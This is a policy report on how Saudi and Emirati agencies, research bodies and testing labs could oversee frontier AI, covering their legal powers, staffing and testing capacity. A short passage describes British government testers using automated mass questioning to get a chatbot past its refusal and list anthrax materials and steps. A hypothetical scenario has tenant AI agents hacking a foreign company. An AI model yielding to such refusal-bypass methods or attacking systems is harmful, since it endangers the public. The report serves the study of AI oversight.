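The table shows what each agency could do in two cases under the rules in force in late 2026. In case A, a developer trains a frontier model on computing power rented from Nebius at Oxagon. In case B, a tenant's AI agents break into a company abroad.

| Task | SDAIA | CST | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of a training run in advance | No duty on anyone to report it | No known duty on cloud companies to report it | No duty to report it, but inspectors can ask |
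| Require tests for dangerous abilities | No, unless the draft policy takes effect | No | Perhaps, for hacking ability |
| Order better protection of weights | Only where personal data is at risk | Partly, through cloud rules | Yes |
| Stop a training run | Only by acting against unlawful use of personal data | Only by suspending a provider | In urgent cases, for a breach of its rules |
| Cut off agents during an attack | No | Through the cloud provider | Probably |
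| Obtain logs | Records of personal data | From providers it regulates | Yes, by inspection or seizure |

SDAIA would probably hear about the run in case A only by chance or through HUMAIN. At the speeds calculated earlier for the Abu Dhabi campus, a run of 10²⁶ operations on 50 MW would take about eleven weeks, long enough for SDAIA to send questions and receive answers within the proposed 20 business days. On 200 MW the run would finish in three weeks, before the answers were due. In both cases, the answers would be about personal data.

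NCA could do more. Its inspectors could check how the developer protects its weights and order improvements from whichever company's systems were at fault, be it DataVolt, Nebius or the developer. NCA might also be able to regulate the model itself. Decree M/117 makes it a violation to produce or use software "related to cybersecurity" without any required licence or screening, and that wording could plausibly cover a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software. Nobody is known to have tested this reading, and it would not help with a model that could assist in making a pathogen.

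The same inspection powers might deter developers. Inspectors who may copy any data on a system could presumably copy a model's weights, and they work for an authority whose board includes the head of the intelligence service. An American developer would have to consider that before training at Oxagon, and American officials might object on its behalf. A regulator that only needed to test a model would not have to hold a copy of it.

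If HUMAIN trained the model itself, the same laws would formally apply, but the crown prince chairs both HUMAIN and SDAIA. NCA, which reports separately to the king, would therefore have the most freedom to object.

Case B suits NCA better. Its statute lets it exchange information with its counterparts abroad, so a European cybersecurity agency could contact it directly instead of waiting for a formal legal request to be processed. NCA could then order Nebius to disconnect the tenant's machines. Its emergency power extends to individual components of a system, so the order could leave a hospital's servers in the same building running.

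The power depends on a breach of NCA's rules, and breaking into a foreign company is primarily a crime under a separate law. NCA could probably find a breach, since carrying out cyber operations without a required licence violates its rules. Its inspectors must pass evidence of a crime to the criminal authorities, who would investigate alongside them.

Log retention is less of a problem in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE. NCA's Essential Cybersecurity Controls require government bodies and critical operators to keep security logs for at least 12 months. If NCA classed the Oxagon site as critical, investigators would have a year's record of which machines had connected to the victim. Those logs might not show what instructions the agents had received or why they attacked. Investigators would need the tenant's own records for that, and no Saudi rule yet clearly requires a developer to keep them.

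It is also unclear whether anyone at the site would have to report the attack. NCA's statute requires organisations to report threats to their own security, and here the threat is to someone else's. SDAIA might hear of the attack first if the victim held data about people in Saudi Arabia and had to notify SDAIA of the breach. Whether SDAIA would tell NCA the same night would depend on unpublished arrangements between the two agencies.

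### When the agencies disagree

The agencies' powers could also overlap. If weak security exposed personal data in a training set, SDAIA could act under the Saudi PDPL and NCA under its own controls. The October draft would add an overlap with CST. Two articles on marketing currently apply without prejudice to the telecoms laws. National Law Review notes that the draft removes those words, which leaves it unclear whether CST's rules on unwanted messages would still apply.

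Saudi officials settle most such conflicts before a rule comes out. The Bureau of Experts, a legal office attached to the Cabinet, reviews draft laws and consults the ministries they affect. The agencies' boards also overlap. The interior minister joined SDAIA's board in 2019, according to Ajel News' *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019), and his deputy sits on the NCA's board.

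No published procedure appears to cover disputes between the three agencies during an emergency. They report to different people, so a dispute would go to someone with authority over both sides. The Cabinet could decide between CST and SDAIA, but a conflict with NCA could require a royal order. In practice the crown prince would probably settle either one, without having to give reasons.

A company facing conflicting orders from two agencies could challenge them in the Administrative Court, and it has 60 days to appeal an NCA penalty. It would have to obey an emergency shutdown order immediately.

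## Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council as model builder and policy voice

Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) still both builds models and advises on policy, whereas SDAIA handed its language model to HUMAIN. ATRC's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, has publicly argued that someone other than the developer should test powerful models. ATRC is an obvious candidate to do this testing because it employs some of the few people in the UAE who have trained a large model.

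### A research council without inspectors

Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, then the ruler of Abu Dhabi, founded ATRC with Law No. 14 of May 2020, which also abolished a research authority the emirate had set up the year before. The law, published in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020), gives ATRC eleven functions, most of which concern funding research and using the results. ATRC proposes research policy to the emirate's Executive Council, runs programmes, awards grants, sets up companies and earns money from inventions. No article lets it inspect companies, test other organisations' products or impose penalties.

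A page from the Abu Dhabi Space Debate conference credits ATRC with "driving policy and regulation", but under the law it can only propose legislation related to its own work. It has also had less say over AI policy since 2024, when the ruler made AIATC responsible for it. Al Bannai has one of AIATC's nine seats.

ATRC has one power that could help with safety. With the Executive Council's approval, it sets the standards for government-funded research contracts, so it could require safety tests of any model built with its money. The requirement would not apply to G42 or OpenAI unless they took such a contract.

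ATRC has its own legal personality, which lets it sign contracts and go to court, but it has little independence from the emirate's government. The Executive Council approves its budget, plans and structure, and can place it under another body. The Executive Council's chairman appoints ATRC's board for renewable three-year terms and also appoints its secretary general, whose term is not specified. ATRC's law, unlike the nuclear regulator's, has no rule on conflicts of interest. ATRC reports to the Executive Council every three months and has no duty to publish the reports. The first chairman of its board was Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, who now chairs the Executive Council.

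ATRC works through three organisations. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) does the research, in ten centres covering subjects such as AI, cryptography, quantum technology and directed energy, according to ATRC's *Our Structure*. ASPIRE funds projects and runs international competitions. VentureOne, launched in 2022, turns the results into businesses.

ATRC does not appear to publish its total budget. It says it awarded 40 million dirhams ($11 million) to 53 research projects in 2021. It later set aside $200 million for a scheme that offers its technology to developing countries, AgroSpectrum reported. Neither sum shows how much TII spends on AI. The law also lets companies pay for specific research, and ATRC can spend that money outside its approved budget. If ATRC became a tester, it could end up testing a company that funds it.

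### Falcon, from the frontier to small models

TII became known abroad in 2023 through its Falcon language models. Falcon 40B, which has 40 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), ranked first on Hugging Face's leaderboard of openly available models that spring. TII at first wanted a 10% fee from anyone whose commercial application of the model earned more than $1 million, according to *Falcon Ascends*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. TII soon dropped the fee and released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, as it announced in *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023).

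TII released Falcon 180B in September 2023 under a licence it wrote itself. According to TII's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies could sell products built on the model, but the licence restricted selling shared access to it. The advocacy group Open Future objected in *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* that such terms break the open-source standard. TII (2024) again used its own licence, adapted from Apache 2.0, for a smaller model in May 2024.

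The misuse policy that TII (2023) attached to Falcon 180B had four rules. Users could not break the law, exploit or harm minors or other living beings, spread provably false information in order to harm people, or defame and harass anyone. The policy didn't mention weapons or hacking, so only the general ban on illegal use covered them. TII had no practical way to enforce these rules against someone running downloaded weights on a private machine.

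Even Falcon 180B fell below the training-compute thresholds that regulators now use. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads, according to its Hugging Face page (TII's *Falcon-180B*). Training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. That is less than half the threshold in the EU's AI Act and about a twenty-fifth of the one in California's law.

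Al Bannai says TII first competed at the frontier of language models, then turned towards smaller, more specialised systems. He told an audience in October 2026 that most companies don't need "an extremely large model that can boil the ocean." Khaleej Times reported that the Falcon-H1 family runs from 500 million to 34 billion parameters, and that TII's researchers have made specialised models with as few as 90 million. On 7 October TII launched three more models, including a 7-billion-parameter model of Emirati Arabic, according to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages*. Hakim Hacid, a chief researcher at TII, presents the models' small size as an achievement because it shows what a laboratory can do without vast computing power (WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026)).

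The change of direction makes sense for a publicly funded research institute, but it is less helpful to a future testing body because TII's engineers now work on models far smaller than the ones an overseer would worry about.

### Al Bannai's place in policy

Al Bannai advises the UAE president on strategic research and advanced technology. He was already running the defence group EDGE when he took over ATRC in 2020.

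ATRC's policy work also extends abroad. In January 2026 TII and the World Economic Forum announced an Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies, according to Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce 'Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies'*. The centre belongs to a Forum network with members in the United States, Germany, Saudi Arabia, Japan and India. Its aims include shaping global policy on new technology, and it plans pilot projects and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under relaxed rules.

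"Frontier" in the centre's name refers to new technology in general. The centre focuses mainly on quantum computing, robotics, and propulsion and space systems, with "related AI applications" listed last. Its announced role does not include testing AI models.

### The remarks of 6 October

Al Bannai set out his views most fully in an on-stage interview with CNN's Becky Anderson at AI Everything Abu Dhabi, a government-hosted summit. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of frontier models. Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed with him.

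"Nobody is going to slow down," Al Bannai said. He thought governments should stop hoping for a pause and work out how to test models as they grow more capable, and that developers should not be the only judges of whether their models are safe. He wanted independent reviews, common benchmarks and standards that change with the technology, rather than regulations that officials leave unchanged for years.

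He may be right about the race, but his prediction is also convenient for the UAE, which is building data centres for the companies in it. Abu Dhabi's MGX owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The case for independent testing does not depend on his prediction, since a tester would be just as useful if developers did slow down.

He also said that the amount of scrutiny should depend on how people use a system. An AI that writes emails needs less scrutiny than one that chooses hospital tools or directs traffic. This is a sensible way to regulate products, and European law does much the same. But this approach would miss both test cases, because nobody is using the model yet in case A, and the agents in case B may still be in testing, as OpenAI's were in July.

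Al Bannai said that "sovereign AI" requires a country to be able to test, modify and further develop a model, as well as own the intellectual property. If it cannot control the weights, he said, it is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box." He was thinking partly of robots, because an operator who doesn't understand a robot's model cannot know its dangerous edge cases. According to Gulf News' *You won't be able to miss them* (2026), he also said this understanding was essential for building effective circuit breakers.

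By this standard the UAE is already partly a hostage. Al Bannai said the country uses the best closed models from abroad while it builds open ones of its own. Emirati engineers can examine Falcon in detail because the UAE owns its weights, but they learn very little from it about the OpenAI models that government departments are adopting. To examine those, the UAE would need access that only OpenAI can grant.

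He then disclosed that TII is developing AgentGuard, a product that places filters and circuit breakers around AI agents to block actions they should not take. He admitted that it would not catch every case and called it "better than nothing". TII does not appear to have published a technical description. Such a filter might help in case B if Core42 made every tenant at Stargate UAE run its agents behind it. However, it would have to recognise an attack among millions of ordinary actions, and tenants would have to accept a state laboratory's software between their agents and the internet. If Abu Dhabi ever made such filters compulsory, TII would also be selling a type of product that the government required.

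Anderson put the main objection to Al Bannai, asking who provides the checks when the UAE government can invest in AI, regulate it, buy it and build it at the same time. Al Bannai acknowledged the tension but said that "the genie is out of the box" and that nobody could wait for a perfect formula.

His reply addressed whether to wait, which Anderson had not asked. A government can separate the body that tests AI from those that build it without pausing anything. Elsewhere in the talk, he named bold, fast-moving regulators as the UAE's main advantage and said clients value their responsiveness more than the underlying AI model. If regulators' speed helps attract clients, they will find it awkward to keep those clients waiting.

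The mixing of roles was visible six days later, when Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Dubai's crown prince and the UAE's defence minister, attended an ATRC meeting about TACTICA AI. The company uses TII's technology to support decisions in defence, security and crisis management. WAM's *Hamdan bin Mohammed attends Advanced Technology Research Council meeting in Abu Dhabi* (2026) lists among those present TACTICA's co-founder, Chaouki Kasmi, who is also TII's chief innovation officer, and Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister. The builders were therefore presenting a product to a likely customer with the chairman of the federal AI authority present. WAM did not report any sale.

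### Could ATRC do the testing?

ATRC has much of the necessary skill. TII's researchers have trained large models from scratch, so a developer's engineers could not easily mislead them about how training works. The institute also has centres for cryptography and secure systems, which would help it judge how well a developer protects its model weights. It has sold cryptographic AI technology to the American firm OPAQUE, so at least one foreign company trusts its security work.

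Testing for dangerous abilities, however, requires different skills. Testers have to draw out what a model can do, and they need specialists in fields such as virology and hacking to judge its answers. TII has no known record of testing another developer's frontier model this way. When it launched its new speech-recognition model in October, it reported accuracy partly on its own internal benchmarks. Developers normally do this, but Al Bannai said nobody should rely on it alone.

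ATRC has no mandate to test AI models, but the Executive Council could easily give it one without a new statute, because the 2020 law lets the Council change ATRC's functions "by deletion, addition or transfer". ATRC would almost certainly need a further law, though, to make OpenAI hand over a model or to fine Core42 for refusing.

Without one, it would depend on consent. Altman has said that OpenAI will give independent evaluators employee-like access to its systems, but OpenAI would choose the evaluators and would have reasons not to choose TII, which releases competing models and works with a foreign defence ministry. TII's move to smaller models makes it less of a rival than it was in 2023.

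G42 would be harder to test for a different reason, because Al Bannai sits on AIATC with G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, and its chief executive. If G42 refused a test, ATRC would have to turn to the Executive Council, whose chairman, Sheikh Khaled, is Sheikh Tahnoun's nephew. Al Bannai could raise a concern privately with these men more easily than almost any other official could, but he has no protection if he publishes one.

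TII has built its reputation on releasing open models, which could also affect its judgement. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a strict tester might advise against releasing the most capable models this way. TII signed voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but if it helped write a standard limiting open weights, it would be restricting its own releases.

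Open models offer one place to start, because anyone can test them without permission. In September another Abu Dhabi institute, IFM, released six models along with their training data, code and intermediate versions (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Abu Dhabi AI Institute Releases Fully Open-Source Models With Training Data, Code*, 2026). TII could test them for dangerous abilities at little cost and publish the results, good or bad. Publishing unfavourable findings about a neighbouring institute would be better evidence of TII's independence than speeches.

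### Builders and testers elsewhere

Dubai has already separated the two jobs for driverless cars. Dekra, an international vehicle-testing company, will run the city's new test centre for its first three years, according to The National's *Dubai unveils advanced testing ground to prepare autonomous vehicles for the roads* (2026). Dekra doesn't sell vehicles, and passing a bad one could damage its reputation in other countries. Abu Dhabi could hire an outside AI evaluator in the same way, although far fewer companies do that work.

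South Korea's AI Safety Institute is closer to what ATRC might become. In 2024 the government put it inside ETRI, a state research institute that also develops AI, which gave the testers colleagues and computers from the start. But South Korea's strongest models come from private companies such as Naver and LG, so the testers mostly evaluate models built elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute hires researchers from AI developers but builds no commercial models, so it avoids having to judge its own.

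American developers may also organise testing among themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. If the companies set up this body, they could tell Abu Dhabi that it has already tested their models. Al Bannai would then have the independent testing he asked for, but it would be done in America by a body that its own members might fund, and ATRC would have to ask that body for the results.

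## Technical staff and testing capacity

A government needs people who can test frontier models if it does not want to rely on American companies' own test results. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has published a count of such people, and the number is probably very small. Both countries have plenty of engineers who can train or run AI models, but most work for the companies and laboratories that a regulator would have to evaluate.

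### What testing takes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best benchmark for testing capacity because few governments have spent as much on this work. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy and operations teams, and £66 million a year (about $89 million). In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

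The institute needs engineers who can get past a model's refusals to find out what information it can provide. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it listed the materials and steps. Another attempt took about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT.

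Specialists then have to judge the answers, because a recipe for a pathogen can look convincing and still fail at a step that only a microbiologist would notice. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving lists the main catastrophic risks AISI considers as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

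Testing also uses a lot of computing power, because a model given too little of it looks safer than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could usually complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they could usually complete tasks that take about 14 hours. At the higher limit, ten attempts at each of the 78 tasks in one of AISI's comparisons could use 39 billion tokens on a single model.

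Finally, testers need the model before its release, but no British law requires developers to provide it. AISI has no regulatory power and relies on voluntary agreements. The New York Times reports that companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they trained their best models. So even AISI, the yardstick here, meets only some of the five requirements of oversight.

### People who can build models

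The UAE's main source of AI researchers is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. It began teaching graduate students in January 2021 and had around 100 faculty by 2025. Its first class, of 59, graduated in January 2023, and roughly 100 people a year have graduated since. The first undergraduates arrived in 2025 and will not finish until 2029.

MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which released the six fully open models in September, opened in 2025 with laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley, so some of its staff are based far from any Emirati regulator. The university also has close ties to the companies. Its board of trustees has included Khaldoon Al Mubarak, as chairman, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, who both sit on Abu Dhabi's AI council.

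Some MBZUAI researchers already know a good deal about testing. In 2023 Yuxia Wang, Preslav Nakov, Timothy Baldwin and colleagues published *Do-Not-Answer*, a set of 939 questions that a responsible model should refuse, and tested six language models on it. Researchers at the university later made a set of nearly 6,000 questions in Arabic, which developers test less than English. A Gulf institute could become the best in the world at this useful work. But these questions measure only whether a model refuses a request, not how much it would help someone who got past the refusal.

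King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), Saudi Arabia's strongest research university, could probably supply biologists, AI researchers and computing power to a Saudi testing institute, but no agency is known to have asked it to examine a frontier model. KAUST opened in 2009 and has roughly 2,000 students across all the sciences. In 2021 it hired Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, to direct its AI programme. It also has a group that studies the genomes of pathogens. Its Shaheen III supercomputer contains 2,800 Nvidia chips.

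The teams that train the two states' own models are smaller than one would expect from their publicity. The 2023 paper on TII's first Falcon models has 14 authors, and the 2024 paper on SDAIA's ALLaM has about 25. HUMAIN reportedly had about 120 specialists when it released its chatbot in August 2025. G42 has said it employs more than 20,000 people, but most of them do not train models. Many of the UAE's genomics specialists work for M42, a health company that G42 and Mubadala formed in 2023. An Emirati regulator that wanted a biologist to examine a model at Stargate UAE might have to borrow one from M42, an affiliate of the site's landlord, G42.

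### People employed to oversee them

The AI and Data Authority has not published a headcount. Its staff presumably came from the three bodies it absorbed. Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces formation of UAE's AI and data authority* (2026) lists the authority's functions, which include research and technical advice but not testing other organisations' models.

Government departments across the UAE also have more than fifty chief AI officers, who oversee particular uses of AI and address their risks. Ray and colleagues write that their authority varies. They could catch a bad system that their own department was about to buy, but none of them has a reason to inspect a commercial data centre.

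SDAIA does not appear to publish its headcount either, and some of its model builders probably left with ALLaM. The 2020 national strategy set a target of 20,000 data and AI specialists by 2030, and SDAIA's academy trains some of them. In 2025 SDAIA also launched a campaign to teach a million Saudis the basics of AI. These programmes should give SDAIA more people to recruit from, but few of the trainees will learn to test a frontier model. SDAIA may soon need people who can do this, because its draft Responsible AI Policy would require it to accredit developers' safety tests.

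Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) is probably better placed to test AI models. It counted nearly 20,000 cybersecurity specialists in the country in 2023, and they are better able to judge a model's hacking ability than its other dangerous abilities. But most of them work for companies and other agencies, and defending a bank's network is a different job from testing whether a model can attack one.

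| Body | Known staff | Tests other developers' models? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | Yes, by agreement |
| MBZUAI, including IFM | About 100 faculty (2025) | As research only |
| TII | 14 authors on the Falcon paper (2023) | No known frontier tests |
| G42 | More than 20,000, in all its businesses | Not as a public body |
| AI and Data Authority | Not published | No announced role |
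| UAE national test lab | Not published | Yes, for clients |
| KAUST | About 2,000 students in all sciences | As research only |
| SDAIA | Not published | Only if its draft policy takes effect |
| HUMAIN | About 120 AI specialists (2025) | No |
| NCA | Not published | Not known to |

The biggest training plan in either country is the UAE's, which aims to teach 80,000 government employees to work with AI agents. An official who learns to hand permit applications to an agent does not learn how to test what else it can do. The training might still help a little if employees have someone competent to report problems to, since people who use agents every day can notice odd behaviour.

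### The National AI Test and Validation Lab

Of the two countries, only the UAE has a national laboratory that tests AI models for outside clients. The Cyber Security Council, the federal body that coordinates cyber policy, announced the lab on 4 May 2026 with the American networking company Cisco and Open Innovation AI, whose software manages clusters of AI chips. The council governs the lab, Cisco provides the infrastructure, and the two companies' products run the tests.

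The lab checks six things, according to WAM's *UAE Cyber Security Council, Cisco, Open Innovation AI establish national AI test* (2026):

- whether a model is robust and safe;
- whether attackers can manipulate it, for example with instructions hidden in a document;
- whether it leaks data;
- whether anyone has tampered with the model or its weights;
- whether an agent uses its tools in risky ways;
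- whether the system follows UAE rules on AI, cloud services and cybersecurity.

It also compares systems with four published references. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, so it covers procedures more than the model. MITRE ATLAS catalogues ways attackers have interfered with AI systems. The American government's NIST framework is a voluntary guide to managing risks. OWASP, a non-profit group of software-security specialists, lists common weaknesses in language-model applications and agents. None of the four sets a limit on how much a model may help someone build a weapon.

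A system that passes receives a national certification mark. The lab serves government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure, banks, hospitals, and energy and telecoms companies. It also accepts UAE-based developers that want to show their products meet national requirements before selling them, according to TahawulTech's *UAE CSC, Cisco and Open Innovation AI set up National AI Test*. No published law requires any developer to use the lab.

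TahawulTech described the lab as already operational in May. Since then neither the council nor its suppliers appear to have announced a certified system or published a passing score. Seven months is a short time for a new certifier, and the lab may have tested systems for government clients without saying so.

### Whether the lab could find a dangerous ability

The lab was built mainly to protect organisations that use AI. Its tests are well suited to checking, for example, whether a stranger could trick a bank's chatbot into revealing customers' accounts. Overseers of frontier models would want to know whether a model could harm people outside the organisation using it, such as by helping someone plan an attack on a power grid. A model capable of this might still pass the lab's tests if it resisted every trick in them.

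The planned volume of work also suggests fairly shallow tests. Abed Benaichouche, the chief executive of Open Innovation AI, told WAM that he expected the lab to analyse "tens to hundreds of thousands of agents per year". Even 10,000 a year would be about 27 a day, and testing each with the 39 billion tokens in the earlier example would take 390 trillion tokens. The lab will presumably run an automated check that uses far fewer tokens on most of them, which is reasonable for customer-service agents but inadequate for a new frontier model.

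The council could add a deeper testing programme for a few powerful models. The lab already has Nvidia chips, automated tools for attacking models and a test for how agents use their tools, which is relevant to case B. The programme would also need specialists in biology and offensive hacking, and an agreement with each developer for access before release. The council probably has, or can call on, people who understand hacking, but nobody has announced that biologists work there.

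AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to The New York Times. If the Emirati lab tested as rigorously, it could not certify any frontier model without accepting some serious failures. Certification could still avoid misleading people if the council published which failures it had accepted. Otherwise, a hospital director might assume the mark guarantees more than the testers intended.

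The press release *UAE Cyber Security Council, Cisco and Open Innovation AI establish national AI*, published on Zawya, calls the lab's assessments "independent". Cisco, one of the lab's suppliers, is also one of the companies behind Stargate UAE, so a critical finding about a model there could embarrass it. Cisco and the other supplier, Open Innovation AI, also sell AI security products. If the lab's tests reward the protections those products offer, buying the products might be a developer's easiest way to pass.

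The council has commercial partners beyond the lab. In October it began a new phase of a software-security project with Microsoft and G42's cloud company, Core42, according to Al Bayan's *مجلس الأمن السيبراني و"Core42" و"مايكروسوفت" تعزز أمن البرمجيات* (2026). The same day it announced plans for a centre with the IT contractor SCC Middle East. Al Bayan reported that the centre would train staff, test start-ups' products and then help selected Emirati technologies find customers abroad. The council could therefore end up certifying products that it is also helping to sell.

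### Foreign testers and their employers

A UAE testing team would probably consist largely of foreigners, who make up 89% of the population according to Ray and colleagues. They also cite a Stanford index that ranks the UAE 22nd of 24 countries for concentration of AI talent. Google funded their study, and the UAE's embassy funds other work at their centre, so these unflattering figures are unlikely to reflect hostility to the country.

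Foreign experts often make good inspectors, and FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, relied on them from the start. But an unwelcome finding could put their jobs at risk. A foreign tester who loses a government job usually loses the residence permit attached to it, and so does the tester's family. The next employer in the same field may well be G42, TII or another body with ties to the people embarrassed by the tester's findings. A cautious tester could soften the wording of a report, and nobody outside the institution would know.

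The UAE already gives some foreign workers residence permits that don't depend on an employer. Its Green Visa lets skilled foreigners sponsor themselves, and some scientists can get a ten-year golden visa. Giving every tester one of these permits would cost almost nothing and would make it less risky for them to write frank reports.

Foreign teams also leave. Three of the 14 Falcon authors, Julien Launay, Daniel Hesslow and Baptiste Pannier, founded a start-up in Paris in 2023, the year Falcon came out, and a fourth, Guilherme Penedo, moved to Hugging Face. TII could replace them and kept releasing models. Such losses would hurt a regulator more, because its testers need to know what a developer told them last year and whether it kept its promises. The Iranian strikes on data centres in 2026 must have made it harder to persuade people to stay.

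Training citizens is the long-term answer. In September the UAE started Cybrani, which links universities with industry and gives students mentors and practical cybersecurity problems to work on, according to The National's *UAE launches Cybrani initiative to help students develop cyber security skills* (2026). Graduates of such programs will still be junior when the first large clusters open, and state companies will also want to hire them.

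Those companies can usually outbid a regulator. AISI has the same problem, since it pays most staff no more than £145,000 ($195,000) while AI developers offer millions. Many people have joined anyway because they believe in the work. Ian Hogarth, its chairman, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value. Abu Dhabi's AI council has not asked its members to make a comparable sacrifice.

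### Hiring, contracting and borrowing results

Optimists can argue that money solves much of this, and the sums are small. A British tester on £145,000 takes home about £89,000 after income tax and national insurance. Neither Gulf state taxes salaries, so either could match that take-home pay with a salary of about $120,000. Salaries for a hundred testers would total about $12 million a year, roughly what HUMAIN is borrowing to buy chips for one megawatt of data-centre capacity.

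A new institute could build on existing tools, since AISI gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and released more of its engineering tools in June 2026. Britain also built its testing capacity quickly. It set up a taskforce under Hogarth in mid-2023, and by November 2024 its institute had published a joint test of an Anthropic model with its American counterpart. A Gulf government that began hiring today could plausibly have a useful team before the later phases of its largest data centres open.

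A Gulf institute could offer higher salaries than AISI but might still struggle to attract the very best people. AISI's staff accept lower pay partly because they expect their findings to influence a government and the developers. A Gulf institute would have to convince recruits that their work would not be ignored. Publishing a critical report early on would do much more to convince them than a high salary.

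Contractors could fill the gap sooner, much as FANR used them for half of its review of the Barakah plant. There is also a local precedent in AI. ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, has agreed with the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology to develop ways of testing groups of cooperating AI agents, according to Middle East AI News' *ADIA-LIST alliance tackles multi-agent AI risks*. Most tests examine one agent at a time, so these methods could be valuable for a data centre running many agents. A foreign contractor's staff would also have homes and careers elsewhere, which gives them some protection.

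Few firms can test frontier models, and they need the developer's cooperation as much as a state laboratory would. Local chips don't remove that need, because a tester can run a closed model on them only if the developer hands over the weights. Testers usually work through the developer's own servers instead. US export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, so a developer may want a say in who joins the testing team.

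The cheapest option is to rely on tests done elsewhere. This makes sense for a finished American model, since repeating months of British work in Abu Dhabi would add little. Britain has said it would publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But AISI keeps much of its research private, and its public reports may leave out the details a data centre operator would need.

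Foreign results are also less dependable than they looked a year ago. In September 2026 AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. By October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Gulf states should expect to wait longer than Britain did for access to new models.

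Another country's report on a model also couldn't help much in case B, because investigators would need the logs of the particular agents that attacked. Britain has set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate such incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Neither Gulf government has announced a similar unit, although NCA has the legal powers that such a unit would need.

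A model trained in the Gulf would have no foreign test results unless its owner invited outside testers to evaluate it. HUMAIN or TII could do this without a new law by offering its next model to AISI before release and agreeing in advance to publish the results.

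## What the two governments have chosen to regulate so far

Neither company is known to have made such an offer, and neither government has publicly asked for one. But both governments are willing to regulate technology. They have set targets and written rules for the parts of AI they care about, and the UAE has run its own tests. These choices are better evidence than ministers' speeches of how they would use stronger powers over frontier AI.

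### Adoption, data, content and culture

The UAE has put most of its effort into using AI. In April 2026 the Cabinet decided that AI agents should run half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said he would judge departments on "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years* (2026). Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and a brother of the president, oversees the plan.

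The strategy the Cabinet approved in November added more targets. According to Gokulan in *UAE's next AI leap*, departments should halve the time their operations take, improve the quality and accuracy of their output by 90%, and keep at least 90% of their agent systems on secure government infrastructure. It is unclear how a 90% improvement would apply to an office whose output was already mostly accurate. The main target of 50% also depends on which services count. Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of an Emirati finance company, told Computer Weekly in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% was achievable if it included services where AI only assists, but that trust and accountability would limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

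Saudi Arabia's Year of AI is a looser campaign. SDAIA has also drafted an AI-First Policy, which would make adopting AI a top priority for government bodies, according to DGA Group. In June SDAIA published a policy that lets the government earn money from licensed data products but bars it from selling the raw data.

Both governments are stricter about where data is kept. A federal law in the UAE has barred most transfers of health data abroad since 2019, and SDAIA's October proposal would make companies keep personal data inside Saudi Arabia.

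The two governments are strictest about what people publish online. Saudi Arabia's 2007 cybercrime law carries up to five years in prison for material that offends public order or religious values. In September 2025 the UAE's media regulator said nobody may use AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval. A federal decree-law in force since January 2026 also requires online platforms with users in the UAE, including foreign ones, to protect children. Both states are therefore willing to impose duties on American technology companies.

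In November 2025 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, launched "AI in the Ring", which tests AI systems, including the American models ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, with 250 prompts about the country's history, culture and social norms. Al Qaydi (2025) reports in *UAE launches 'AI in the ring'* that Al Olama promised to share the results so that developers could see how their models interpret the country's values. His reason for the test was that people will increasingly ask these systems about the UAE.

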